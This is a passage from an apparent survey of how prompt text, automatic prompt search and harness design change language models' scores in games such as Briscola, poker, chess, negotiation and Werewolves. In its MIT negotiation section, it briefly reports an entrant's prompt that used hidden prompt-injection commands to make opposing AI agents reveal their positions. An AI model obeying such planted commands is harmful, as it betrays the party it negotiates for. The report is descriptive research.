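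Whether a model reasons before answering predicts the Hanabi results much better. It is consistent with the scores of Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini changing in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues also found that Qwen3-235B never solved their trap when it answered without reasoning, whatever help it received. But the Hanabi data cannot show whether non-reasoning models failed because the calculations were too hard or because Sherlock made them rate the moves before giving an explanation. Running Sherlock again with the explanation first would help settle this.

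The most natural explanation for Llama's behaviour is that the advice conflicted with the model's own strategy, but the evidence comes from one model and one decision. This explanation is less convincing for Sherlock, since a model that already had a better strategy could have ignored the advice and kept its Watson score.

Some evidence also suggests that added text can distract a model. In five-player games, Gemini Flash averaged 3.3 points with no belief graph, 1.7 with the most detailed correct graph and 1.9 with a wrong one. If the correct graph was no better than the wrong one, the harm probably came from the added text itself rather than its content. But each average comes from only ten games, and none of the studies that found harm tested irrelevant text of the same length.

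## Automatic prompt search and prompt-writing contests

If the best advice depends on the model, researchers can search for the prompt that suits each one. This shows how much a model's play can improve when only its prompt changes. A program can test prompts in actual games, or a contest can collect prompts from hundreds of people. The automatic search described here roughly doubled the win rates of two models from 2024.

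### How MEMO searches for a prompt

MEMO is the prompt optimiser that Xie and colleagues built. It never changes the model's weights, and the same model plays the games, reviews them and rewrites the prompts. The search runs as follows:

1. MEMO starts with eight prompts: the original and seven variants. For each variant, the model edits the original to suit a randomly chosen style of play, such as aggressive, defensive or deceptive.
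2. Each prompt plays 50 games against the same model using the default prompt, with seats swapped where the first move matters.
3. A rating system called TrueSkill gives each prompt an estimated skill, μ (mu), and an uncertainty, σ (sigma). MEMO ranks the prompts by μ − κσ, where κ (kappa) sets the penalty for uncertainty and equals 1 here.
4. The model reads a sample of the finished games and writes down lessons from them.
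5. MEMO stores the lessons in a memory bank. It adds new lessons and merges similar ones. If a new lesson contradicts an old one, it deletes both.
6. The best prompts survive. New ones replace the rest, some written in another random style and others edited to include lessons from the bank. In the next round, three-quarters of the prompts also come with a sample of stored lessons.

After five rounds, or 2,000 games, MEMO returns the prompt with the highest score.

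The penalty in step 3 keeps a prompt from ranking high because of a few lucky wins. Suppose a new prompt has won all three of its games and has a μ of 30 and a σ of 6, while an older one has a μ of 28 and a σ of 2. Subtracting σ gives scores of 24 and 26, so the older prompt ranks higher until the new one has played more.

From the second round on, MEMO starts 40% of games from a saved position instead of the beginning. It is more likely to choose rare positions, weighting each by (1/n)^0.6, where n is the number of times the position has come up. A position seen once is about five times as likely to be chosen as one seen 16 times. This gives the model more chances to learn from situations that seldom occur in ordinary play.

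### Results in five games

Xie and colleagues tested MEMO on five games: Kuhn poker; Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources that they value differently; Two Dollar, in which they bargain over how to split $2; Briscola, an Italian card game; and Simple Tak, a race to connect opposite edges of a small board. For each game, the researchers ran the search three times and tested each resulting prompt in 50 games against each of three models not used in the search.

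They also trained Qwen-2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to wins and losses. The table gives win rates.

| Game | GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | GPT-4o-mini, MEMO | Qwen, plain prompt | Qwen, MEMO | Qwen, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation | 31.3% | 54.9% | 24.0% | 48.0% | 41.1% |
| Two Dollar | 32.2% | 52.4% | 17.1% | 48.4% | 30.4% |
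| Kuhn poker | 39.1% | 55.6% | 45.3% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Briscola | 0.3% | 42.7% | 2.8% | 31.1% | 53.3% |
| Simple Tak | 21.4% | 41.8% | 15.1% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Average | 25.1% | 49.5% | 20.9% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

On average, Qwen did about as well with MEMO as with reinforcement learning, which used 38,000 games to MEMO's 2,000. MEMO did better in the negotiation games and Kuhn poker, and reinforcement learning did better in Briscola and Simple Tak. An appendix gives slightly higher MEMO results for those last two games, which would make the two averages equal. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also improved with MEMO, from 27.4% to 40.8%.

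The paper's claim that MEMO is much more stable than reinforcement learning is not well supported. The paper compares relative standard errors of 6.4% for MEMO and 43.3% for reinforcement learning, but the first figure measures variation between separate searches with GPT-4o-mini. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning only once, and the 43.3% matches the average spread of its results across the three opponents. By that measure, Qwen with MEMO would score about 55%, making it less stable than Qwen with reinforcement learning.

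Three existing prompt optimisers, TextGrad, MIPRO and GEPA, raised GPT-4o-mini's average to between 32.0% and 36.7%. MIPRO and GEPA may have been at a disadvantage because of how the researchers adapted them to games. A prompt earned credit if it led the model to repeat moves from won games and avoid moves from lost ones, so it lost credit for a good move if the game was later lost. MEMO instead judged prompts by whether the model won when using them.

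Xie and colleagues also tested parts of MEMO separately on the Two Dollar game, Kuhn poker and Briscola. GPT-4o-mini averaged 23.8% with the plain prompt, 27.1% with only the tournament that selects prompts, and 34.2% with only the memory bank. With both, it averaged 48.1%, and adding replay raised that to 50.2%. They conclude that memory matters most, but more than four-fifths of the gain from memory alone came from Briscola, where GPT-4o-mini's score with the plain prompt was suspiciously low.

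### Why GPT-4o-mini almost never won at Briscola

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini won 0.3% of its Briscola games. It won 30.4% with a generic instruction to reason step by step and 45.1% with a tree-of-thought prompt, slightly above MEMO's 42.7%. Neither of these two prompts contains advice about Briscola, so the model could win far more often without learning anything new about the game.

Briscola depends heavily on luck, so weak strategy alone can't easily explain such a low win rate. Players win tricks to collect points, and cards of one suit, the trumps, beat all others. In *Beyond the briscola advantage*, Giacomelli (2026) simulated about a million games between three simple strategies. The player who held more trumps won 63% of the games that were not tied. The weakest strategy had about a quarter lower odds of winning than the best one, which would turn an even chance into roughly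 43%. Giacomelli did not test a player that chose at random or consistently wasted its best cards, so extremely bad play remains a possible explanation.

Alternatively, the harness may have rejected many of the model's replies. Briscola players may play any card in hand, so almost every choice is legal. The prompt asks for "[play X]", where X is the card's position from 1 to 3. A model could still fail by naming the card instead of its position, or by choosing position 3 near the end, when it has only two cards left. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that check whether moves are legal. The Briscola program took two learning steps and the chess program took 64, which suggests that Briscola's legal moves are easy to define, though a model can still make illegal ones.

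The other evidence is mixed. In one example from Simple Tak, GPT-4o-mini leaves out the square brackets that the game's instructions specify when it is given a plain prompt. It includes them when given a prompt that was learned in Kuhn poker and contains a reminder about correct formatting. The prompt learned in Kuhn poker also raised the Briscola win rate to 22.2%, although the model could hardly have learned Briscola strategy from poker.

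However, GEPA gave the model feedback whenever a move was invalid, and the model still won only 3.3% of Briscola games with GEPA's prompts. If formatting were the only problem, that feedback should have helped more. The reasoning prompts could also have improved the play itself, because a model that answers without reasoning may waste its aces and trumps.

Xie and colleagues do not report how many moves the harness rejected, so the cause is uncertain. TextArena, the software that runs most of these games, handles invalid moves separately from wins and draws, which should make them easy to count. Another check would be to test a player that chooses legal moves at random. If it won far more than 0.3% of games, illegal moves would be the likely explanation.

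Without Briscola, the average benefit of the generic reasoning prompts almost disappears, while most of MEMO's gain remains. Over the other four games, GPT-4o-mini averages 31.0% with the plain prompt, 31.2% with step-by-step reasoning, 32.2% with tree of thought and 51.2% with MEMO.

### Transfer to other games and models

If MEMO's text teaches strategy for a particular game, it should help most in that game. In some cases, text from a different game worked better:

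- In Kuhn poker, GPT-4o-mini won 65.0% of games with text learned in Simple Tak and 57.2% with text learned in Kuhn poker.
- In Simple Tak, it won 47.8% with text from the Two Dollar game and 30.7% with text from Simple Tak.

Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from general habits, such as considering the opponent's aims or checking a move's format. However, transfer did not always help. Text learned in Briscola lowered the win rate in Simple Tak by 7.1 points.

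Xie and colleagues also gave the text that GPT-4o-mini had learned to two other models in three games. The weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, improved in all three, with a gain of 35 points in the Two Dollar game. The non-reasoning version of Grok-4-Fast gained 23.3 points in that game but lost 8.0 in Briscola and 6.0 in Kuhn poker.

The authors suggest that the borrowed advice interfered with strategies Grok already had. That would fit the Hanabi results, where the same detailed prompt helped some models and harmed others. But Grok's losses are small enough to be due to chance if each win rate comes from 150 games, as in the main tests. The larger gain in the Two Dollar game is much less likely to be due to chance. So text learned by one model can help another, but its effect has to be measured for each model.

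### Playbooks compared with generic advice

A learned prompt might help only because any strategic advice makes a model more careful. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested this using *playbooks*, which are strategy notes that a model writes after reading ten games it has played against itself. It compared them with advice that the model wrote without seeing any game or its rules.

The test used three games with secret teams. In Werewolves, villagers vote to remove the werewolves hidden among them. In Spyfall, everyone except the spies knows a secret location, and in Resistance, spies try to sabotage missions. One team received the added text, and the other used the same model without it. Each condition covered 60 deals per side in each game, and the researchers compared the results with ordinary play on the same deals.

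The table shows the average change in Elo rating, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Qwen3-32B played with its reasoning mode off.

| Added text | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic advice | −17 (−53 to +19) | −18 (−59 to +24) |
| Playbook written from the rules alone | −157 (−208 to −106) | +16 (−22 to +55) |
| Lessons from the last three losses | +19 (−18 to +57) | +9 (−35 to +50) |
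| Playbook from the same game | +51 (+16 to +90) | +22 (−9 to +55) |
| Playbook from the other games | −13 (−51 to +24) | −45 (−88 to −7) |
| Playbook from all the games together | −25 (−64 to +16) | −21 (−69 to +16) |

GPT-5-mini did 68 points better with the playbook from the same game than with the generic advice, which is the best estimate of what lessons from the game itself added. A gain of 51 points over ordinary play would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. The result for Qwen is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

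Almost all of GPT-5-mini's gain came from Werewolves. The werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67% with the playbook; with generic advice, it was 43%. In Spyfall and Resistance, the playbook changed win rates by four points at most. The researchers then had the model write three more playbooks, each based on games it had played with the previous one. With these, the werewolves won 47%, 55% and 50% of their games, so the first playbook's result may have been partly luck.

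The playbook that GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone shows how harmful untested advice can be. It recommended voting against a player to see who would defend them. Villagers who followed this advice cast 48% of their votes against werewolves, down from 68%, and werewolves who followed it drew suspicion. In Resistance, the playbook told spies to sabotage every mission with two spies on it, which exposed both of them, and the spies won only 2% of their games. A search like MEMO's would probably have discarded the playbook after a few rounds of losses.

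Unlike MEMO, this study found no average benefit from lessons learned in other games. This may be because MEMO's models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-7B, made basic errors that almost any careful instructions would correct, while GPT-5-mini already reasons before it answers. The games also differ, so this is only a guess. Both teams always used the same model, so the successful playbook may exploit GPT-5-mini's habits and work less well against other models.

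### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a contest in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiating agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report on 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents designed by 278 participants. All the agents ran on the same model with the same settings. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that OpenAI provided access to the model.

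Participants practised by having agents bargain over a used lamp, and a preliminary round tested their prompts on the sale of a table. They then had five days to revise their prompts, with a rental negotiation added to the practice tasks. The organisers warned them not to tailor their prompts to the details of these tasks. In the final, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, so all faced essentially the same opponents.

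The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and understanding, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both.

Warm agents earned more points overall in the rental and job negotiations, and claimed more value in the price negotiations, because they reached deals more often. In completed deals alone, however, they earned fewer points in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals.

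Some prompts also used tactics that had little to do with tone. The best prompt overall had the agent analyse both sides' goals and plan its strategy before negotiating, and keep that plan hidden from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. The prompt that claimed the most value contained hidden commands to make the other agent reveal its position, a technique called *prompt injection*. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. Such a prompt works by changing the text its opponent receives, so it could lose much of its advantage against a better-protected opponent.

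### Many authors and one model as a natural experiment

The MIT competition comes close to a natural experiment on prompts, meaning one that lets researchers study cause and effect using differences they did not assign. Every agent used the same model and faced the same scenarios and opponents, so consistent differences between agents must come from their prompts. Hundreds of authors also produced a much wider range of ideas than one research team probably would.

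The tournament provides weaker evidence about which part of a prompt made the difference. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written clearer instructions or known more about negotiation. The analysis accounts for dominance but not for these other differences. To test warmth directly, researchers could rerun the tournament with the same prompts, adding or removing only the warm language.

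The large number of negotiations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Repeated negotiations measure each agent's performance precisely, but the conclusions about warmth are based on at most 451 different prompts. Those conclusions also depend on the other entrants. Many participants expected ruthless agents to win, and warmth may be especially useful with opponents who are quick to walk away. The same model played both sides of every negotiation, so the results might partly reflect how that model responds to friendly language.

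### What a successful search shows

A successful search gives a lower bound on a model's ability. GPT-4o-mini won 49.5% of its games with MEMO's prompts, so it could play at least that well against those opponents, allowing for chance. Another prompt might do better, since MEMO did not always find the best text. In Briscola and Kuhn poker, a generic prompt or text from another game sometimes gave a higher win rate. A failed search therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

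The lower bound is reliable only if the final test uses new games. When a search compares many prompts, the winning prompt's score partly reflects luck in the games used to select it. MEMO avoids this problem by testing its final prompts in new games against different opponents. The MIT competition also used new scenarios in its final.

Games played during the search should count in the same way as games played in training, because both provide experience used to improve the model's play. MEMO's 2,000 games do not include those used to choose its settings. Xie and colleagues tried 14 combinations on the Two Dollar game and five on Kuhn poker. If each combination needed a full search, this took another 38,000 games, as many as the reinforcement learning run. They could reuse the settings in other games, but a comparison based only on the final search leaves out the games used to choose them.

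Their token counts also leave out some of the resources used. The reported average is about 91,000 output tokens per search, or 45 per game played. This is too few to include the model's moves, so it probably covers only the writing of lessons and prompts. In the MIT competition, many of the participants also put in several days of work.

In an extreme case, the search can produce a complete player. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write and revise programs that play 16 single-player games without calling a language model. The searches took 89 rounds on average. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Once the search is done, running the programs costs almost nothing.

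## Experiments on how prompt text changes the choice of a move

A change in score shows that a prompt mattered, but not how it affected the choice of a move. The text might change what the model infers about its opponent, or how it uses that inference to choose a move. It might also resemble games in the model's training data, or make each move slightly better or worse, which adds up over a long game. Some evidence for these mechanisms comes from interventions, in which researchers changed the prompt or the model and measured the moves. Other evidence is only correlational, and some explanations are still conjecture.

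### From a belief about the opponent to a move

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, first posted in May 2026 and later revised, tests whether models act on what they have worked out about an opponent. Many of its experiments use a repeated game in which two players choose A or B at the same time in each round. The prompt lists the payoffs and the earlier rounds, and the model replies with a single letter. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the prompt does not state.

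The researchers used a *linear probe* to find out what information the model holds about its opponent's strategy. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of that strategy. The researchers fitted the weights on 65% of 4,000 games and tested the probe on another 20%. They took the hidden states from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move.

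The paper calls this estimate the model's internal belief. In four of five tests across three games, it was more accurate than the answers Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B gave when asked directly. But a probe can find information a model never uses. In the repeated game, the opponent's strategy is close to a count of its past moves, and a similar formula using only the game record did nearly as well as the probe.

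The *best response* is the move with the highest average payoff against a given opponent. Suppose move A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 3 and 5. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and B averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, so A is the best response.

Across 1,000 games, the best response to the probe's estimate earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem because the model's play was measured by the probability it gave to each letter, so a model that gives the better move a probability of 99% still earns slightly less than a player who always chooses it. However, the models also did worse when only their preferred move was counted. By another measure, Llama fell well short, achieving only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play,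 the same as a player who chooses the better move 67% of the time.

The paper attributes this gap to a failure to turn beliefs into actions, but some of it may have nothing to do with beliefs. The payoffs are random, so in half of all such games one move is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, depending on the opponent's move. A model that chose A there would have failed to compare the payoffs, since it needs no belief about the opponent to see that B is better. Results for the games where the better move depends on the opponent would be a better test of the paper's explanation.

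The authors also added the probe's weights to the hidden states to push the model towards a different estimate of its opponent. In about 70% of trials, this moved its play closer to how it played when that estimate was true. Chance would give 50%, and the result for gpt-oss in a larger version of Kuhn poker was roughly that. The estimate therefore seems to affect moves in the repeated game, but not strongly. The probe may also capture only part of what the model uses.

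The evidence that the model identifies its opponent before choosing a move is only correlational. Models process text in a series of layers. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to read at around layer 30, and the model's next move became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40.

### Writing the belief into the prompt

Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt changed the models' play considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. A test that added a false estimate or an irrelevant sentence instead would show how much of the change came from the information in the estimate.

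In a related experiment, the models played best when the prompt contained the least information about the opponent's possible strategies. With that prompt, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. Both models did worst with the prompt that listed the most strategies. The authors hypothesize that the extra text may have misled the models, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

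### The bias towards the option labelled "A"

Some of the weak play has a simpler cause, a bias toward A. When A was the best response to the probe's estimate, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, Llama gave B a much lower probability, which varied widely from game to game.

Listing B before A tested whether the model preferred the letter A or the first option. This is a clean test because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. The model still preferred A. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

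As in Foster's experiment, a test that used only one labelling could mistake this bias for good or bad play.

Newer models had less trouble with these games. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, leaned towards B instead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before answering and mostly avoided the bias. In games with two moves, GPT-5.4 mini came close to the best response to its own stated beliefs. Following those beliefs exactly would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of these games, compared with 28.1% of games with three moves.

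### From a stated rule to a move

A prompt can also include a rule for choosing the move. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this in June 2026 with Texas Hold'em poker and a rule based on *pot odds*. These are the share of the final pot that a player has to pay in order to call:

pot odds = call / (pot + call)

In one of Wang's example prompts, the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, so the pot odds are 10/25, or 40%. A player who calls and wins 40% of the time gains 15 chips in four hands out of ten and loses 10 in the other six, and so breaks even. If the chance of winning, called *equity*, is above 40%, calling is better than folding on average, ignoring any later bets.

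Four copies of the same model played at each poker table, each with a different system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the details of the hand). One prompt was plain, one required step-by-step reasoning, and one assigned a "tight-aggressive" character. The fourth gave the pot-odds rule, which is to fold if equity is below the pot odds and to call or raise if it is above. Each of three models played 200 hands. A program estimated the equity in each position and used a fixed rule to decide which move was correct. The table shows how often the models chose the correct move.

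| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Step by step | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Character | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Pot-odds rule | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

The rule did not reliably improve these scores. Haiku and DeepSeek scored slightly higher with the rule than with the plain prompt, but those gains could easily be chance. Flash-Lite's drop is less likely to be chance, but decisions within a hand are related, so the evidence for it is weaker than the same number of independent decisions would provide.

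The scores also do not show whether the models followed the rule in the prompt. The prompt allows a call or a raise when equity is above the pot odds, but the scoring rule requires a raise when the difference is at least five percentage points. In the example above, a player with 60% equity who called would follow the prompt and still lose the mark. Taken literally, the scoring rule also requires a raise with almost any hand when there is no bet to call, since the pot odds are then zero. Good players often check in that position.

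### Checking the model against its own numbers

Wang's second experiment avoids this mismatch. Haiku had to write down its estimate of equity, the pot odds, the scoring rule and its decision, so that Wang could check whether the decision followed from the model's own numbers. There were 653 errors with all four lines readable:

- In 38%, the estimate of equity was far off.
- In 33%, the decision contradicted the rule that the model had just written.
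- The remaining 29% were borderline cases.

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. It should have raised by its own rule, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". This type of error made up a much smaller share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors (8.4%), and that model more often misjudged its equity.

Haiku almost always carried out the decision it had stated. When Wang read that decision from a labelled line in the reply, the move differed from it 0.7% of the time. A cruder parser, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", gave a rate of 26.4%, because it often picked up moves that the model had considered and rejected.

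When Haiku broke its rule, it was too cautious in 99.5% of cases, which Wang attributes partly to a habit of hedging. But a raise is the most aggressive move, so a model told to raise can break the rule only by being too cautious. The figure would be more informative alongside the number of times the rule required a fold or a call.

Stronger evidence for hedging comes from an experiment in which Wang told two of four Haiku players to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about the hand. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the scoring rule rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Both prompts contained the same rule, so the firmer instruction changed how Haiku used it. These results do not show that Haiku played better poker, because the rule is crude and Wang did not judge the prompts by chips won.

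### Recall of chess games from training

Websites usually publish chess games in PGN, a format that gives the players' names and often their ratings, followed by numbered moves. A model trained on many such records might play better if its prompt looks like one, though most of the evidence for this is old.

On 18 September 2023, Slatton reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player, and never tried an illegal move. GPT-4 lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead, even when the prompt described the board and asked for reasoning. GPT-4 was generally the more capable model, but the version Slatton used was trained for conversation, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was a *completion model*, which continues a text. Carlini built a chess bot with the completion model and had it continue a game record in PGN format that included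 the players' names and ratings. Carlini thought the ratings made little difference but did not test this.

These comparisons change both the model and the prompt. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes experiments in which the blogger Dynomight changed the prompt for a single model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o played almost as well as the completion model when the prompt included three examples and required it to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one.

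This intervention shows that the prompt affected how GPT-4o played chess, but the explanation is still conjecture. Repeating the moves puts something like a game record directly before the new move, which may explain the effect. But it also gives the model more text in which to work out the position, and the examples could help for other reasons.

Kolasani and colleagues tested the layout of the board in their 30-game chess experiments. They showed models the position as a board of chess symbols, a board of letters, or FEN, a one-line code common in chess software. At low reasoning effort, o4-mini scored 73.3 with symbols, 88.3 with letters and 95.0 with FEN. Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7, 63.3 and 63.3, respectively.

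o4-mini's gain with FEN is larger than chance would usually produce. Familiarity is one possible explanation, but FEN also records details that a picture of the board leaves out, such as whether a player may still castle. If familiarity is the cause, it is unclear why Grok gained so little.

Full game records do not always have an advantage. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compared PGN and FEN while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on chess, and chose FEN because it shortened the prompt without reducing performance. A model trained on one format may no longer need prompts that resemble older game records, so the result is weak evidence about models without such training.

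### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Newer models still play much better in familiar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* tested models on well-known openings and on positions with randomly placed pieces. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash at its lowest reasoning setting gave an illegal move in 0.2% of the openings and 51.6% of the random positions. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%.

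The Gemini figures are easier to interpret because only about 0.5% of Gemini's answers across all the positions in the study were not valid chess notation, compared with 14.4% of Claude's. Such answers make up nearly half of the Claude answers counted as illegal moves.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate helped more in familiar openings than in random positions. The average loss, meaning how much a move worsened the position according to a chess engine, fell by 77% in the openings and by 65% in the random positions.

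The study supports the idea that models rely on familiar positions, but the evidence is correlational because the random positions also differ from the openings in the number and arrangement of pieces. The prompt format stayed the same throughout, so the study does not test whether models also need a familiar format.

### How small changes add up over a game

A prompt that only slightly changes the quality of each move could greatly change the result of a long game. If a player has the same chance p of a serious mistake, or blunder, on every move, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of playing n moves without one is (1 − p)^n. Over 40 moves:

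| Blunders per move | Chance of a game without a blunder |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Preventing one blunder in every hundred moves could therefore raise the share of games without a blunder from 45% to 67%. A player makes at most two decisions in a hand of Kuhn poker, so the same improvement would have little effect on a single hand.

Real blunder rates can be much higher. Kolasani and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it reduces the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort. By the formula, it would play 40 moves without a blunder in about 0.9% of games at low effort and 18% at medium effort.

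Real mistakes are not independent. Difficult positions tend to produce several in a row, and a player who is already losing badly cannot lose another 30 points. Suppose a model never blunders in half its games and blunders on 4% of moves in the other half. Its average rate is 2%, but it plays about 60% of its games without a blunder, rather than the 45% expected if blunders were independent.

A blunder also matters only if the opponent takes advantage of it. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3 against the random player despite frequent blunders. A prompt that prevented many of these blunders might barely change that score but make a large difference against a strong chess engine.

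The arithmetic shows that small changes could have large effects, but this explanation for the effects of prompts in real games is still conjecture. Kolasani and colleagues compared blunder rates across models and levels of reasoning effort, not prompts. A direct test would measure one model's blunder rate under two prompts and check whether the difference predicts its results in full games.

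## What published benchmarks put in their prompts, and errors that look like weak play

The experiments described so far changed the prompt and measured the effect. A benchmark usually gives every model the same prompt and publishes one score for each, so readers cannot tell how the models would have scored with a different prompt. Some benchmark reports include enough detail to show that advice in the prompt, or a fault in the harness, produced part of the results.

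### Two sentences of advice in a rules-only prompt

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a two-player war game. Each side mines resources, builds units and tries to destroy the enemy's base, but sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Tanks or a nuclear bomb can destroy the base. To launch the bomb, a player needs 25 uranium and a finished silo, and must already have found the enemy base.

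Ricci wanted the models to discover their own strategies, so the prompt was meant to contain only the rules and the reply format. But during all 54 matches, which ended by 18 June 2026, it also advised players to "Scout with a drone early" and to send tanks and a scout into the enemy's territory to disrupt its economy.

Ricci flags three findings that these phrases may have affected:

- Models often scouted early, and built 251 drones.
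- Tanks were the most common unit, at 576 of the 1,221 units built.
- Models seldom tried to win by military conquest.

Ricci considers the findings on diplomacy and the tone of messages unaffected, along with the balance between nuclear and military wins. The judgement about wins is doubtful. Players won 46 matches with the bomb and four with tanks, and a phrase that discouraged military wins would have left more matches to be won with the bomb. The second phrase directs tanks at the enemy's economy instead of its base, and Ricci reports that models mostly used tanks to defend and to fight over the centre. The first phrase helps with a nuclear win, because a player must find the enemy base before launching.

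Ricci calls the two phrases the most important limitation of the data and says that rerunning the matches without them did not fit the budget. The per-match costs listed in the paper for each model add up to about $82 for all 54 matches. Ten matches with a corrected prompt would have cost roughly $15 and could have given an early indication of whether scouting and tank production fell.

A re-run would also have given players advice, since it is hard to write long rules without recommending anything. The corrected prompt, which Ricci prints in full, still includes advice to "keep scouting" and to defend new buildings. Its sample reply orders a drone, moves a tank and builds a mine. GPT-3.5 copied from the sample reply in its StarCraft II prompt. Newer models may copy less, but Ricci did not test this.

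### Modules that can be switched on and off

*LMGAME-BENCH*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead gives the models a good deal of help, but splits it into separate modules to measure what each one adds. The six games are Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Tetris, Candy Crush, 2048 (merging numbered tiles), Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney.

- For the four grid games, the perception module reads positions directly from the game's software and writes lines such as "Box at (2,3)". For the other two, OpenAI's o3 describes what is on the screen.
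- The memory module adds the last few positions and moves, with a short reflection on them that o3 writes.
- The reasoning module switches long reasoning on or off.

The researchers tested the first two modules separately in Sokoban and 2048, with models from 2024 and 2025. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Game and model | No modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
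| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

In Sokoban, the score is the number of boxes on targets. The two reasoning models scored much higher with a readable board, while GPT-4o placed no boxes with any combination of modules.

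The 2048 scores are logarithmic, so ten more points means double the total. Llama's 44.6 corresponds to a total of about 22, which takes only a few merges of the smallest tiles. Random play scores 100.4, a total of about 1,050. Bad strategy is unlikely to explain a score so far below random play. The harness ends the game after ten consecutive turns that leave the board unchanged, so Llama probably kept repeating a move that did nothing. A record of recent turns would help it stop repeating the move, and the memory module alone raised its score to 98.1. With both modules, Llama scored only slightly above random play, so the modules seem to have stopped it from getting stuck without making it good at 2048.

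*LMGAME-BENCH* also compares ten models with and without the full set of modules. With the modules, the average score rose in all six games. The researchers call the gain significant in five of them, but three of those results are just below the usual 5% threshold. Only the Candy Crush gain, from an average of 92 candies cleared to 309, remains significant after correcting for six tests.

The modules also affect how far apart the models score. Among the six models tested on separate modules, the gap between the best and worst grew from 1.3 boxes to 5.3 in Sokoban. In 2048, it shrank from 76 points to 15 because the modules helped the weakest models most.

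The researchers measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was lower with the modules in 22 of 32 combinations of model and game, including all eight in Candy Crush. But the coefficient also falls when the mean rises and the standard deviation stays the same. In Candy Crush, the standard deviation rose for four of the eight models. For o4-mini, it rose from 50 to 198 candies, while the mean rose from 111 to 487. Scores varied less relative to their mean, but two runs of the same model could still differ widely.

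### Standardised prompts

*LMGAME-BENCH* also tries to make scores depend less on who wrote the prompt. It first puts every prompt in the same layout, with the last few turns and their rewards, then the latest reflection, then the current position. It then revises the text with an optimiser from the software library DSPy. Five different models each get up to 20 steps to improve the prompt, and the benchmark uses the version with the best average score across the models under test.

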